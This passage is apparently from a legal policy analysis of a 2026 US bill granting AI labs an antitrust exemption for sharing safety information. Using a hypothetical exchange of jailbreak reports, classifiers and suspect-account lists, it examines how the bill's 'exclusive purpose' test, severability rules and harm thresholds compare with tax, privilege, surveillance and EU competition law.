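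*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary of the bill from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, makes the exemption sound narrower than it is. It describes companies sharing information "specific to" covered risks, whereas the bill requires only information "relating to" them. A report on a universal jailbreak relates to bioweapons but is hardly specific to them. A court should follow the bill's text, but a cautious company lawyer might use the summary's narrower wording.

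The exclusive purpose test is awkward even for the threat the sponsors emphasize most. According to the summary, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to copy them cheaply. Sharing signals about those accounts would protect national security, but also Anthropic's own investment. A start-up that lost access because of a mistaken signal could argue that the commercial purpose was substantial. Anthropic would then have to prove otherwise, although nearly every company that resists copying has some commercial reason to do so.

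### "Exclusively" in tax law

The bill's definition closely resembles a rule for charities, and the drafters may have borrowed it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), a nonprofit bureau sought an exemption from social security taxes for corporations "organized and operated exclusively" for purposes such as science and education. The bureau warned the public about fraud and taught consumers how to avoid it, but it also promoted a profitable business community. The Court held that a single substantial purpose outside the list disqualifies a corporation, however important its educational purposes are.

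If courts read the 2026 bill the same way, they will not weigh one purpose against another. A lab would fail the purpose test if it shared a safeguard to prevent a nerve agent attack and had stopping scams as a substantial second reason, even though the attack would be far worse.

The Treasury later put the idea into a rule. According to the IRS, the federal tax agency, an organization operates "exclusively" for exempt purposes only if it engages "primarily" in activities that accomplish them. It fails the test if work for other purposes takes up more than "an insubstantial part" of what it does. A lab might cite the word "primarily" to argue that "exclusive" means little more than "main", but the limit on other activities makes that argument weak. An organization that devotes 70 percent of its work to education and 30 percent to non-exempt purposes engages primarily in education, but it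 would still lose the exemption.

Courts have not set a percentage for "insubstantial". The nearest figures come from a separate rule that a charity may not devote a substantial part of its activities to lobbying. In *Seasongood v. Commissioner* (1955), a federal appeals court considered less than 5 percent of a group's time and effort not substantial. In *Haswell v. United States* (1974), the Court of Claims considered roughly 17 to 21 percent of a group's spending substantial, though it also weighed other facts. These cases suggest that a fraud purpose would have to be quite small, but it's unclear from them what a court would count when judging a classifier.

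Courts also infer purposes from results. Tax Notes' *American Institute for Economic Research v. United States* summarizes a decision that denied a research institute a tax exemption because it sold two of its publications purely for gain and its receipts were large enough to show a substantial business purpose. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about a safeguard that Lab A says it shared to prevent weapons attacks but that mostly catches scammers. Lab A could still rely on other evidence of its purpose, since the summary also says that the size of a group's profits is not necessarily decisive.

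Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an organization with a stated charitable purpose also fails the purpose test if its founding documents expressly allow it to do more than an insubstantial amount of work outside that purpose. By analogy, a permanent sharing agreement between two labs could put their antitrust exemption at risk if it expressly covered fraud reports, even before either lab had sent one.

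Tax law is more lenient about private benefits that a charity can't avoid. In a 1970 ruling, the IRS allowed an exemption for a group that cleaned a lake for public recreation, although owners of lakefront houses also benefited, because the group could not have cleaned the lake without benefiting them. The ruling is the best tax precedent for a shared jailbreak report. Lab B can't repair a general flaw in refusal without also blocking scams, so the effect on scams should not count as a second purpose merely because Lab A foresaw it. The ruling would not help Lab A with the 56 accounts it knew only for scams, because Lab A could easily have left them out.

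Tax cases are an imperfect guide for applying the bill. They usually concern an organization's work over several years, and a court can measure its budgets and staff time, while the bill may require a court to judge a single email. A tax exemption also reduces government revenue each time someone qualifies, which is a reason to read it strictly. An antitrust exemption harms the public only if it protects conduct that harms competition, and most jailbreak reports don't harm competition.

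### Lawyers' messages with two purposes

Courts have struggled with a similar problem in attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep requests for legal advice confidential in a lawsuit. Messages to company lawyers often concern business as well as law.

*In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) concerned a former employee who accused a military contractor of defrauding the government in Iraq and sought the records of the company's internal investigation. The trial judge ordered the company to hand them over, reasoning that government rules required the investigation whether or not the company wanted legal advice. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned that order, holding that attorney-client privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that finding the one primary purpose of a message with two overlapping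 purposes "can be an inherently impossible task".

The federal appeals court in San Francisco took a stricter approach in *In re Grand Jury* (2021). A law firm had advised a client on the tax consequences of giving up his US citizenship and had also prepared his tax returns, work the privilege does not protect. The court applied a primary-purpose test and left open whether the *Kellogg* version might be better in a close case. It rejected an even looser test, partly because companies might add lawyers to every business decision to keep their discussions secret. The Supreme Court heard argument in the case in January 2023 but dismissed it two weeks later without deciding which test was right.

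The shared jailbreak report resembles the investigation in *Kellogg*. Lab A did one piece of work useful against both weapons and fraud, and ranking those purposes would help a court very little. The list of scam-only accounts is more like the tax returns, because it was separate work that happened to be in the same file.

Judges developed the privilege themselves and can choose how strict to make it, but they can't read "exclusive" in the bill to mean "significant". *Kellogg* is therefore more useful to Congress than to Lab A's lawyers. A mistake in applying the exemption could also do more damage, because the exemption can defeat the whole lawsuit, whereas privilege conceals a message and the other side can still prove the underlying facts in other ways.

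### Foreign-intelligence surveillance

The clearest example of a purpose test that discouraged sharing is in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Act let the government wiretap suspected foreign agents under easier conditions than in a criminal investigation, but an official had to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to get foreign intelligence. The Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft uses much the same wording. Several courts took "the purpose" in the Act to mean the primary purpose.

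Officials at the Justice Department worried that if prosecutors worked closely with intelligence agents, a judge would decide that the main purpose was prosecution. In 1995 the department issued procedures to control contact between the two groups. Staff often applied the procedures more strictly than their text required, and people came to call the result "the wall".

In late August 2001, an FBI agent investigating the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* wanted to help find Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member who had entered the United States. Colleagues told the agent that he couldn't take part because he worked on criminal cases. About two weeks later, Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the colleagues had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could have joined the search.

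Congress changed "the purpose" to "a significant purpose" in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 and specified that coordinating with law enforcement would not prevent an official from making the required certification. In *In re Sealed Case* (2002), a special appeals court held that the government needed a "measurable" foreign intelligence purpose beyond criminal prosecution. The court also doubted that the 1978 Act had ever required foreign intelligence to be the primary purpose.

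AI companies could build a similar wall. Under the bill's exclusive test, a plaintiff could cite the fraud team's involvement as evidence of a second purpose, so a cautious lawyer might keep that team out of discussions with rival labs. In the example exchange, this would exclude the people who discovered the jailbreak and may understand it best. Officials built the original wall to satisfy a primary-purpose test, so replacing "exclusive" with "primary" in the bill might not prevent a new one.

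The comparison is imperfect because a court had to approve the surveillance in advance, whereas two labs can exchange information without anyone checking their reasons until someone sues. Prosecutors and intelligence agents also worked for the same government, while rival labs can profit from misusing their contact. Congress's change had its own drawback, since it made it easier to use intelligence powers in what were mainly criminal investigations. In 2007 a federal judge in Oregon held the change unconstitutional in a suit by Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer whom the FBI had wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An appeals court threw out the ruling because Mayfield lacked standing, without deciding whether the change was constitutional.

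### Using a shared report against fraud

To keep the exemption, a recipient must use the material for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. But the bill doesn't forbid Lab B from also using Lab A's report against fraud. If Lab B breaks the conditions, it loses only a defense to claims about the exchange, and a plaintiff would still have to prove that the exchange was illegal.

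The wording also suggests that Lab B can make some use of the report against fraud without losing that defense. The U.S. Senate text uses "exclusive" elsewhere, but here it requires only that the use be "for" a covered purpose. A duty to "limit the extent" of other uses also suggests that some are allowed.

The better reading is that the exclusive-purpose test applies to Lab B's reasons for taking part in the exchange, and the looser condition on use applies to what it does with the material afterwards. A plaintiff could argue that using the report is itself one of the "actions" for which Lab B must prove an exclusive purpose. But if the exclusive-purpose test already governed every later use, Congress would have little reason to add a separate, looser condition on use.

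How much Lab B can do against fraud then depends on the material:

| What Lab B does | Can Lab B limit the use against ordinary harm? |
|---|---|
| Retrains its model to resist the jailbreak | No, because the same repair blocks weapons and fraud requests |
| Switches on all 12 classifier categories | Yes, by leaving ten of them off |
| Closes nine accounts, eight of them only for scams | Yes, by acting only on the account that also asked about pathogens |
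| Adds fraud tests to its release checks | Yes, by adding only the weapons tests |

The repair should be legally safe, because controls have to be "reasonable" and no control could make the repair work only on weapons. The other three uses are riskier. If Lab B used everything it received against every harm, it would struggle to name a control that had limited that use.

Lab B could still log who opens the material, exclude staff who work on sales, pricing or product plans, require approval for each new use, and delete customer details after its investigation. These controls address the competitive danger that Lab B might learn about a rival's business and act on it. A court that considered the purpose of antitrust law might find them reasonable even if the anti-fraud team had full access. But the bill requires limits on all other uses, including stopping fraud, so Lab B could not count on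 such a ruling.

The conditions also give recipients more reason to worry than senders. If a plaintiff proved that an exchange was illegal and only the sender, Lab A, qualified for the exemption, the recipient, Lab B, could have to pay all the damages. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that an antitrust defendant can't make the other participants pay a share. This is unlikely to happen over a jailbreak report, but the risk could deter a small company from opening one.

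### Permitted secondary uses in the 2015 Act

The 2015 Act takes a more practical approach to information that companies send to the federal government. Agencies may use it for cybersecurity, but also for several other purposes:

- responding to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm;
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting a serious threat to a minor, including sexual exploitation;
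- preventing, investigating or prosecuting certain crimes, including fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

An agency that receives a network address because of a cyberattack can therefore also use it to find someone exploiting a child or stealing identities. The 2026 bill does not give recipients this permission, although fraud and child exploitation are among the most serious harms it omits.

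Congress wrote the 2015 list for government agencies, which need legal authority to use personal information in an investigation. A company that receives information under the Act can use it for cybersecurity and must follow any lawful restrictions the sender sets. Civil liberties groups opposed the list because it let the police use information they might otherwise have needed a warrant to get. That objection is weak when a lab repairs its own chatbot, but stronger when a lab closes a customer's account because a rival suspects the customer.

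A simpler permission for AI companies might let a recipient also use shared material to reduce harm from its own products, but not for pricing, marketing or product planning. Lab B could then switch on all 12 categories without calling fraud a security risk. Congress would not have to define harassment or fraud, because the permission would depend on how the recipient uses the material rather than on which harm it reduces.

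The same clause should also cover Lab A. If Lab A knows that Lab B may lawfully use the report against scams, a plaintiff could argue that stopping scams was part of Lab A's purpose in sharing it. Congress could borrow from the PATRIOT Act's rule on coordinating with law enforcement and specify that a sender's awareness of a permitted use does not by itself show a second purpose.

### The example exchange under each test

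Lab A has to prove its purpose by a preponderance of the evidence. If a court judged the items in its package one at a time, the likely results would be these:

| What Lab A sent | Exclusive | Primary | Significant | Any genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak report | Probably exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Classifier with 12 scores | Doubtful | Probably exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Four accounts that asked about pathogens, and 20 weapons conversations | Probably exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
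| 56 scam-only accounts, and 180 fraud conversations | Probably not exempt | Probably not exempt | Doubtful | Probably exempt |

The head of safety's case for sharing the report is the strongest, because she couldn't have warned Lab B about the weapons problem without describing the flaw. Her case for sharing the classifier is weaker, although her evidence that concern about weapons prompted the exchange should satisfy a primary-purpose test.

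Lab A would need a separate reason for sharing the scam-only accounts and fraud conversations. It could say that the owners of the 56 accounts had a jailbreak that also unlocked weapons help, and that the fraud conversations gave Lab B a baseline for understanding the weapons results. Both reasons could be genuine, but Lab A would have trouble proving that either was its main reason. Under the significant-purpose test, the result would depend on whether anyone had mentioned the reason at the time.

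The burden of proof makes the strict tests even harder to meet. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 45 percent chance that weapons were Lab A's only substantial reason for sending the classifier, a 70 percent chance that they were the main reason, and a 95 percent chance that they were a significant one. Lab A would lose under the exclusive test and win under the primary and significant tests. The exclusive test also requires Lab A to prove that nobody whose reasons count had another substantial purpose. A single enthusiastic message about scams can cast doubt on that, but it is much weaker evidence that weapons were unimportant.

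The bill doesn't specify whose reasons count when several employees take part in an exchange. The fraud team may have written its section of the report to stop fake invoices, while the head of safety approved the package because of the weapons risk. Courts should usually look to the reasons of the person who authorized the exchange, since Lab A would have sent nothing without her approval. Otherwise a company could lose its exemption because an engineer with no authority to share anything had a different purpose.

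If Congress changed the purpose test to require only a significant purpose but left the conditions on recipients unchanged, Lab A could safely send the whole classifier. Lab B would still have to limit other uses of what it received, so it might leave ten of the classifier's categories switched off.

### Pretext and forbidden conduct

The main objection to a looser test is that companies would use safety as a pretext. Two labs that wanted to compare launch plans could add a page about pathogens and call the exchange biosecurity work. They would have to prove under the exclusive test that the launch plans served no substantial commercial purpose, but under the significant-purpose test they might only have to prove that sharing the page about pathogens was a significant purpose of the exchange.

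Ferguson, the FTC chairman, would probably be wary of any change that made an exemption easier to claim. But the suspicions Godoy reported came days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, which carries much more antitrust risk than a jailbreak report.

Just Security defends the exclusive purpose test as one of several safeguards, along with the burden of proof, the recipient's internal controls, notice of planned delays and the government's power to seek an injunction. Schnabel and Crane argue that together these would make abuse of the exemption "highly unlikely". They may be right, but that doesn't show that the purpose test has to be so strict. Every version of the bill also requires good faith, and labs that added a page about pathogens to disguise an exchange of launch plans would fail that requirement whichever of the four purpose tests applied.

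Purpose is also a poor guide to competitive harm. Suppose Lab A sincerely fears a biological attack and tells Lab B its own launch date so that Lab B can finish a safety evaluation in time. Lab A may pass the exclusive test even though the date could help Lab B decide how hard to compete. If Lab A instead sends a repair for fake invoices, it fails the test, even though the repair would hardly harm competition.

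Rules that forbid certain conduct address the danger more directly, because they apply whatever the companies' reasons were. Under the bill's clause, for example, a lab that revealed its prices could not use concern about nerve agents as a defense, even if it proved the concern was real.

But the clause would not apply to the two labs that compared launch plans. If Congress loosened the purpose test, it should add release dates, product plans and customer information to the clause, with exceptions for details the recipient needs to deal with the threat. Lab A could then identify a suspect account but not send a list of its largest customers.

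Forbidden-conduct rules are a much less effective answer for agreements to delay or limit AI. The bill's clause doesn't apply to these agreements, and extending it to cover them could cancel the permission to make them. Under a significant-purpose test, two labs might hold back a new model partly because of a weapons risk and partly because it would take sales from their existing products. The exclusive purpose test is important here because it would deny them the exemption. Congress could therefore keep that test for delays and limits, and require only a significant purpose for exchanges of information. The bill already covers the two activities in separate paragraphs.

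Replacing "exclusive" with "significant" would still be hard to get through Congress, because Sen. Adam Schiff's office promotes the bill as having "strict safeguards to prevent an overly broad application", and the change would make that claim harder to defend. A smaller change would keep the exclusive test and add that an unavoidable benefit against other harms does not count as another purpose. That addition would protect Lab A's jailbreak report, but not its 56 scam-only accounts.

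## Severable provisions

Lab A's 56 scam-only accounts would be less of a problem if losing the exemption for them didn't endanger the rest of the package. A provision is severable if a court can judge it separately and it can lose protection without affecting the rest of the agreement. If Congress made the exemption severable, courts would protect the parts of a safety agreement that address covered risks and judge the rest under ordinary antitrust law.

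Lawyers use "severability" in two other senses. Many contracts provide that if one term proves invalid, the rest should still be enforced. Such a clause governs what the parties owe each other, but it can't bind a customer who sues them under antitrust law. Many statutes also have a severability clause, which covers what survives if a court strikes down part of the law. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to treat the lack of such a clause as a sign that Congress wanted the whole law to fall. The U.S. Senate text has no severability clause and no provision on how courts should divide a mixed exchange.

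### Whether courts could divide an exchange anyway

The bill allows only an insubstantial part of "the relevant action" to be for other purposes, and it doesn't define "action". If Lab A's whole package is one action, the fraud material is a large part of it, and Lab A could lose protection for the weapons material as well. If each item is a separate action, Lab A could keep the exemption for its jailbreak report even if the list of accounts isn't exempt.

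The bill's text gives some support for dividing the package. A company must prove the purpose of its "actions", in the plural, and the bill preserves private lawsuits over any violation "that is not exempt", which suggests that one dispute can include both exempt and non-exempt conduct. A plaintiff would oppose this by citing *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), where the Supreme Court said that courts should look at a conspiracy as a whole. That case did not involve exemptions, but it reflects a habit of antitrust judges that Lab A would have to overcome.

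A cautious lawyer would tell Lab A to send four separate messages. That is easy to do, but an exemption shouldn't depend on how many messages a lab sends. Congress could tell courts to decide separately whether the exemption covers each item of information and each term of an agreement.

Such a rule could greatly reduce what a losing company has to pay. After rejecting some of MCI's claims, the federal appeals court in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983) ordered a new trial on damages because MCI had not separated losses caused by AT&T's unlawful conduct from those caused by lawful competition. The first jury had awarded $600 million before trebling, and the second awarded $37.8 million. If Lab A lost protection only for the scam accounts, a plaintiff would have to prove how much it lost because of that list.

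The jury might still see the exempt items. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court protected lobbying from antitrust liability but allowed trial judges to admit it as evidence of the purpose of other conduct. A plaintiff could try to use the weapons report in the same way, to show how closely the two labs worked together.

### A five-clause agreement

Suppose Lab A and Lab B turn their one-off exchange into a standing agreement with five clauses:

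1. Each lab tells the other about any universal jailbreak it finds, with examples.
2. Each lab supplies its refusal classifier, with all 12 scores, and the recipient decides which to switch on.
3. Each lab sends two lists of suspect accounts. Schedule A has accounts that asked about weapons, and Schedule B has accounts involved only in scams.
4. Each lab lends the other two testers to explain its red-team results, and neither recruits the other's testers for a year afterwards.
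5. If a jailbreak produces fake invoices, both labs stop writing invoices for new customers until both have repaired the flaw.

Under the first three clauses, the labs exchange things and remain free to decide what to do with them. Clauses 4 and 5 restrict what a lab may do, and clause 5 also restricts what customers can buy.

### Hardcore and excluded restrictions in Europe

Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it excuses those whose benefits outweigh the harm. A block exemption is a regulation that excuses a whole category of agreements in advance. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) does this for joint research and development.

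The regulation lists two kinds of restrictions. A hardcore restriction, such as fixing prices or limiting output or sales, removes the exemption from the entire agreement. So does a promise not to do one's own research in the same field after the joint work ends, which is close to what the US government accused the carmakers of in 1969. With an excluded restriction, such as a promise not to license the results to third parties, only the restriction itself loses the exemption. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the 2023 version made explicit that the rest of the agreement remains exempt if the excluded term can be severed and the other conditions are met.

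Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), officials assess an excluded restriction individually and do not presume that it is illegal. The regulation treats agreements that do not meet its other conditions the same way, so it has in effect the no-inference clause that the 2026 bill lacks.

The two labs probably couldn't use the regulation itself. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less when they sign, and much of the agreement is not joint research. But Congress could copy the regulation's structure by treating material about ordinary harm as excluded and joint limits on output as hardcore. Clauses 1 to 4 would then keep whatever protection they qualified for, unless the labs included clause 5, which would remove protection from the whole agreement, even from a warning about nerve agents.

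That is a strong deterrent and easy to explain to staff, but it is harsh, since a sales manager's promise about invoices could expose a safety team that knew nothing about it. It would be better to reserve the hardcore list for terms with no plausible safety reason, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. A pause like clause 5 would then lose protection without removing it from the rest of the agreement. Congress could also borrow the EU rule that when the Commission withdraws the exemption from a particular agreement because of its effects, the agreement remains exempt for the period before the withdrawal. Under that rule, a lab would not become liable for a warning it had already sent.

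### Ancillary restraints in the United States

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed antitrust experts and included, as one answer choice, that existing law can already recognize genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. Courts could do so mainly through the doctrine of ancillary restraints. In *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898), Judge William Howard Taft distinguished agreements whose main purpose is to suppress competition from restrictions that support some other lawful deal. The usual example is a business seller's promise not to open a competing business next door, since few people would buy the business without that promise.

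Courts now ask whether a restriction is reasonably necessary to a legitimate collaboration. If it is, they judge it under the rule of reason, even if it might be illegal per se standing alone. The Ninth Circuit's *Aya Healthcare Services, Inc. v. AMN Healthcare, Inc.* (2021) concerned two agencies that supplied travel nurses. Aya had agreed not to recruit AMN's employees while the agencies worked together, and later sued over the restriction. The court held that the restriction was reasonably necessary to the collaboration, and Aya lost because it couldn't show substantial harm to competition.

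The promise in clause 4 not to recruit borrowed testers is similar, because Lab A would be reluctant to lend its best people to a rival that could hire them the following week. Clause 5 is different, because the labs can exchange jailbreak reports and repair their models without both turning off invoices. A court would therefore judge clause 5 separately and might condemn it per se as a restriction of output, but that would not automatically make the labs liable for clauses 1 to 4.

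The EU also has a doctrine of ancillary restraints, but its test is stricter. The European Commission treats a restriction as ancillary only if the cooperation would be impossible without it, not just harder or less profitable. Clause 4 would probably fail that test, since Lab A could lend its testers without the clause and take the risk.

The doctrine has little to do with clauses 1 to 3, because they don't restrict either lab. It also gives no immunity, so a lab may have to defend even an ancillary clause in a long lawsuit.

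### What the 1993 research Act leaves out

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. The Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing, and the collection and exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify.

The Act then excludes certain activities from the definition, including the exchange between competitors of information about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution that is not "reasonably required" for the venture. Because Congress wrote this as an exclusion from the definition, such an exchange loses the Act's protection while the rest of the venture keeps it.

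If applied to the five clauses, the Act would exclude very little of the fraud material. A transcript of a chatbot writing a fake invoice contains no information about costs or marketing, so the Act would treat it the same way as a transcript about nerve agents. In the 1993 Act, Congress excluded information that could help rivals to stop competing. That seems a better limit for an antitrust statute than one based on the kind of harm.

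| Clause | European structure, adapted | Ancillary restraints | 1993 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak reports | Protected if they reveal a covered risk | No restriction to judge | Included |
| 2. Classifiers | Two scores protected, ten judged separately | No restriction to judge | Included |
| 3. Suspect accounts | Schedule A protected, Schedule B judged separately | No restriction to judge | Probably included, unless the lists reveal unneeded sales data |
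| 4. Borrowed testers | Promise not to recruit judged separately | Probably ancillary | Probably included |
| 5. Invoice pause | Could cost the labs protection for everything | Not ancillary | Excluded |

Felstead proposes amending the Act to permit output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. One of his suggested triggers is a newly identified model vulnerability. Clause 5 might qualify if the labs added a deadline, because that trigger applies whether people use the vulnerability for weapons or fraud. But Felstead is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, and a Congress that adopted his idea might well limit the exemption to that.

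In their inquiry into new guidelines, the FTC and the Justice Department asked whether information and data sharing need more guidance. The agencies could promise to judge safety agreements clause by clause, but that promise would not bind private plaintiffs.

### Where the material divides and where it doesn't

Schedules of accounts are easy to sever. The four accounts used both to run scams and to ask about pathogens go in Schedule A, because Lab B can't investigate the questions without learning who asked them. The other 56 go in Schedule B. If Lab B later finds that the holder of one of those 56 accounts also asked its model about pathogens, the labs can move the entry to Schedule A. Lab A can now send both schedules, because a dispute over Schedule B no longer puts Schedule A at risk.

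Classifiers are also severable if each lab keeps its weapons classifier in a separate file, which a large lab can afford to do.

Clause 1 cannot be severed into catastrophic and ordinary parts, because a universal jailbreak is a single flaw. Lab A can put its weapons examples in one annex and its fraud examples in another, but the method in the body of the report is the same for both. A court could not sensibly protect only half of the method, because it would have to order Lab B to repair its model against nerve agent questions while leaving the same flaw open to requests for fake invoices.

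A model that the labs build together raises a similar difficulty. Felstead lists jointly creating models for safety evaluation among the ways labs could cooperate. To use invented numbers, suppose the two labs train a model to recognize disguised requests, using 5,000 weapons examples and 200,000 fraud examples. It catches 94 percent of disguised weapons requests, while a version trained only on the weapons examples catches 81 percent. Such a gap is plausible because a model can learn from scams how requests are disguised and apply that to weapons. The labs could share only the weaker version, but it would miss 19 of every 100 disguised weapons requests instead of six.

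When an agreement combines different kinds of cooperation, such as research and production, the European Commission looks for its "centre of gravity", based on where the cooperation started and how closely the parts fit together. It then uses the guidance for that part to judge whether the whole agreement restricts competition. In the example exchange, the center of gravity is probably weapons, because Lab A would not have contacted a competitor about fraud alone. But a plaintiff would say that the cooperation started with the fraud team's test, and the court would again have to rank Lab A's purposes.

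### Protecting indivisible material whole

Congress could instead protect indivisible material as a whole if the part that addresses a covered risk could not be shared alone. The EU regulation similarly exempts terms about patents and other intellectual property, which are not themselves research, if they are directly related to and necessary for the research agreement and are not its primary object. Congress should leave out that last condition. If a universal jailbreak produced 19 kinds of ordinary harm and one kind of weapon, parties could again argue over whether the larger number made ordinary harm the primary object.

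The smaller change to the purpose test, under which an unavoidable benefit would not count as another purpose, would protect a lab only if it shared the report because of weapons. Suppose Lab A's head of safety knows that a jailbreak unlocks help with nerve agents but reports it to Lab B mainly because scams are driving away customers. Lab A would still fail the exclusive purpose test. An indivisibility rule would exempt Lab A, because the report's contents and effect on competition are the same whatever her motive. Lab A could prove its case with the report and an expert witness instead of evidence of her motive. Congress would have to waive the exclusive purpose test for indivisible material but keep the requirements of good faith and a connection to a covered risk.

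The result depends on what "could not be shared alone" means. If courts borrowed the EU's impossibility test, the joint model would fail, because the labs could share the weaker version. If they asked whether sharing the whole was reasonably necessary, as in *Aya*, the joint model should pass. The second reading is better, and Congress could write it as a safety test by asking whether removing the other material would significantly weaken protection against a covered risk.

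Even this generous version would leave much of the example exchange unprotected. Lab A can switch off ten of its classifier's scores, so those scores would be protected only if it showed that switching them off made the two weapons scores worse. It can also delete Schedule B, and can replace the 180 fraud transcripts with a fraud rate, as it might when redacting a test report.

Whether a classifier can be divided also depends on how much time there is. A lab that needs two weeks to split one can't do it on the afternoon when someone is using a jailbreak to ask about pathogens. Congress could extend the exemption to the whole classifier for 30 days if the sender replaced it with a divided version by then. Lab B would have to delete the original, and would probably resent losing ten useful scores.

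The rule should also state that recipients do not need controls on the unavoidable uses of an indivisible repair. A court would probably reach that result anyway, but the statute should include a short sentence saying so, so that Lab B does not have to argue the point.

### Bundling on purpose

An indivisibility rule would give companies a reason to combine functions so that they can't be separated. Two labs could train a joint model that detects weapons requests and also predicts which customers will pay for a premium subscription, then claim that nobody could remove the second ability without damaging the first. FTC chairman Ferguson already suspects AI companies' motives for seeking exemptions, and he would presumably distrust their design of a shared model too.

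Applying the rule only to information and tools, and never to promises, would partly solve this problem. The labs can always write two promises as separate sentences, so they could not claim that clause 5 is indivisible from clause 1, however closely they had drafted the two together. The rule would therefore exclude bundled promises, the most dangerous kind of bundling.

Congress could apply a widened forbidden-conduct clause, such as one that covers customer information, to information and tools even when the labs can't remove the forbidden part. The joint model that predicts subscriptions would then not qualify for the exemption, and the labs would have to build another model.

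Bundling fraud protection with weapons protection is much less worrying. If two labs built one classifier so that they could share its fraud scores under the exemption, the main result would be fewer scams, as long as each lab could still choose its own settings. It is hard to identify a customer who would pay more or get a worse product. Congress might still object that the labs had disregarded its decision to exempt only six risks, and a company that evades a limit in one statute may try the same with others.

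Congress could also deny protection to labs that made their material indivisible without a good technical reason, but this would let plaintiffs question every engineering decision. Labs often train one classifier for many harms because it is cheaper, and sometimes because it works better. A court could reasonably start by asking whether the lab had built the classifier for its own product before it agreed to share it. If so, the lab is unlikely to have designed it to get around antitrust law. Courts should look more closely at models that competitors build together from the start, and labs should expect to explain why they didn't build separate models for catastrophic and ordinary harm.

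## Lists of protected harms, information and activities

The 2026 bill's list of covered risks leaves out fraud, so neither a looser purpose test nor a rule for indivisible material would reliably protect Lab A's 56 scam-only accounts. Congress could add fraud to the list or write a different kind of list.

| What the statute lists | Example | What a company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | The six covered risks in the 2026 bill | The exchange relates to a listed danger |
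| Types of information | Threat indicators and defensive measures in the 2015 Act | The material is of a listed type |
| Activities | Experiments, testing and exchanges of research information in the 1993 research Act | The companies did one of the listed things together |

Most statutes combine lists of protected harms, information and activities. The 2026 bill also limits which activities it protects, but its list of harms excludes most of the example exchange.

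### The thresholds in the 2026 bill

Nearly every item on the bill's list has a threshold, and the bill defines none of them. Under the weapons item, AI must have the potential to "substantially facilitate" a weapon's development or deployment. Suppose a novice working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a nerve agent, and a 3 in 1,000 chance with a model's help. The model has tripled the chance but added only 0.2 percentage points. If it raises a trained team's chance from 50 to 60 percent, it has added ten points but increased the chance by only a fifth. A court could find either increase substantial or insubstantial, depending on whether it measures the relative or the absolute change. Given how much harm a nerve agent can do, the court should probably treat both increases as substantial.

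The infrastructure item requires a disruption that is "reasonably likely" to have a "significant impact" on security or on national public health or safety. The June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives also listed "national economic security", which the July bill dropped. An attack that stopped card payments for a weekend, ruining some shops but injuring nobody, would have fitted the June text more easily. A lab could argue that "security" includes economic security, but a plaintiff would point to the deletion.

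The drafters made other changes in the same five weeks. In June, autonomous improvement of AI counted if it created a "reasonable risk" of a weapon, an infrastructure failure or a loss of control. In July, the risk had to be "substantial", but the drafters added threats from covered nations to the possible consequences. They also added distillation to the item on covered nations.

That item depends on who is using AI as well as on what the AI might do. It requires a "significant threat to the national security", but the U.S. Senate text sets no such threshold for unauthorized access that benefits a covered nation, so a lab reporting theft or copying may be able to avoid the requirement.

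The national security threshold therefore matters mainly when a covered nation trains or deploys its own AI without breaking into anything. Two American labs could share information about what a state-owned Chinese developer is building if the model might seriously threaten national security. That information could also help them compete with the developer, and the exclusive purpose test is the only obstacle to that.

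A private Chinese lab might not count as "owned, controlled, or directed" by the Chinese government. But the sponsors' main example is copying by Chinese labs, so a court might read "controlled" broadly, or decide that China benefits whenever a Chinese lab does.

### Counting deaths and dollars

Congress could replace words like "significant" with numbers, as several states have. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, reports that SB 53 and similar state measures set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Earlier bills used 100 deaths. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, and the harm must come from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack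 or serious crime with little human control, or escaping its developer's control.

In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its definition is close to those in the state laws. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it omits their requirement that the harm arise from a "single incident". Three invented dangers show how much the definitions differ:

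| Danger | 2026 bill | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives substantial help with a chemical weapon that could kill or injure 30 people at most | Covered | Below the threshold | Probably below the threshold |
| An AI agent acting alone steals $1.2 billion from one company | Covered only if the theft also fits a listed risk | Catastrophic | Probably catastrophic |
| AI agents acting alone cheat 40,000 people out of $30,000 each | Not covered | Probably not catastrophic, because each theft is a separate incident | Possibly catastrophic, because the losses total $1.2 billion |

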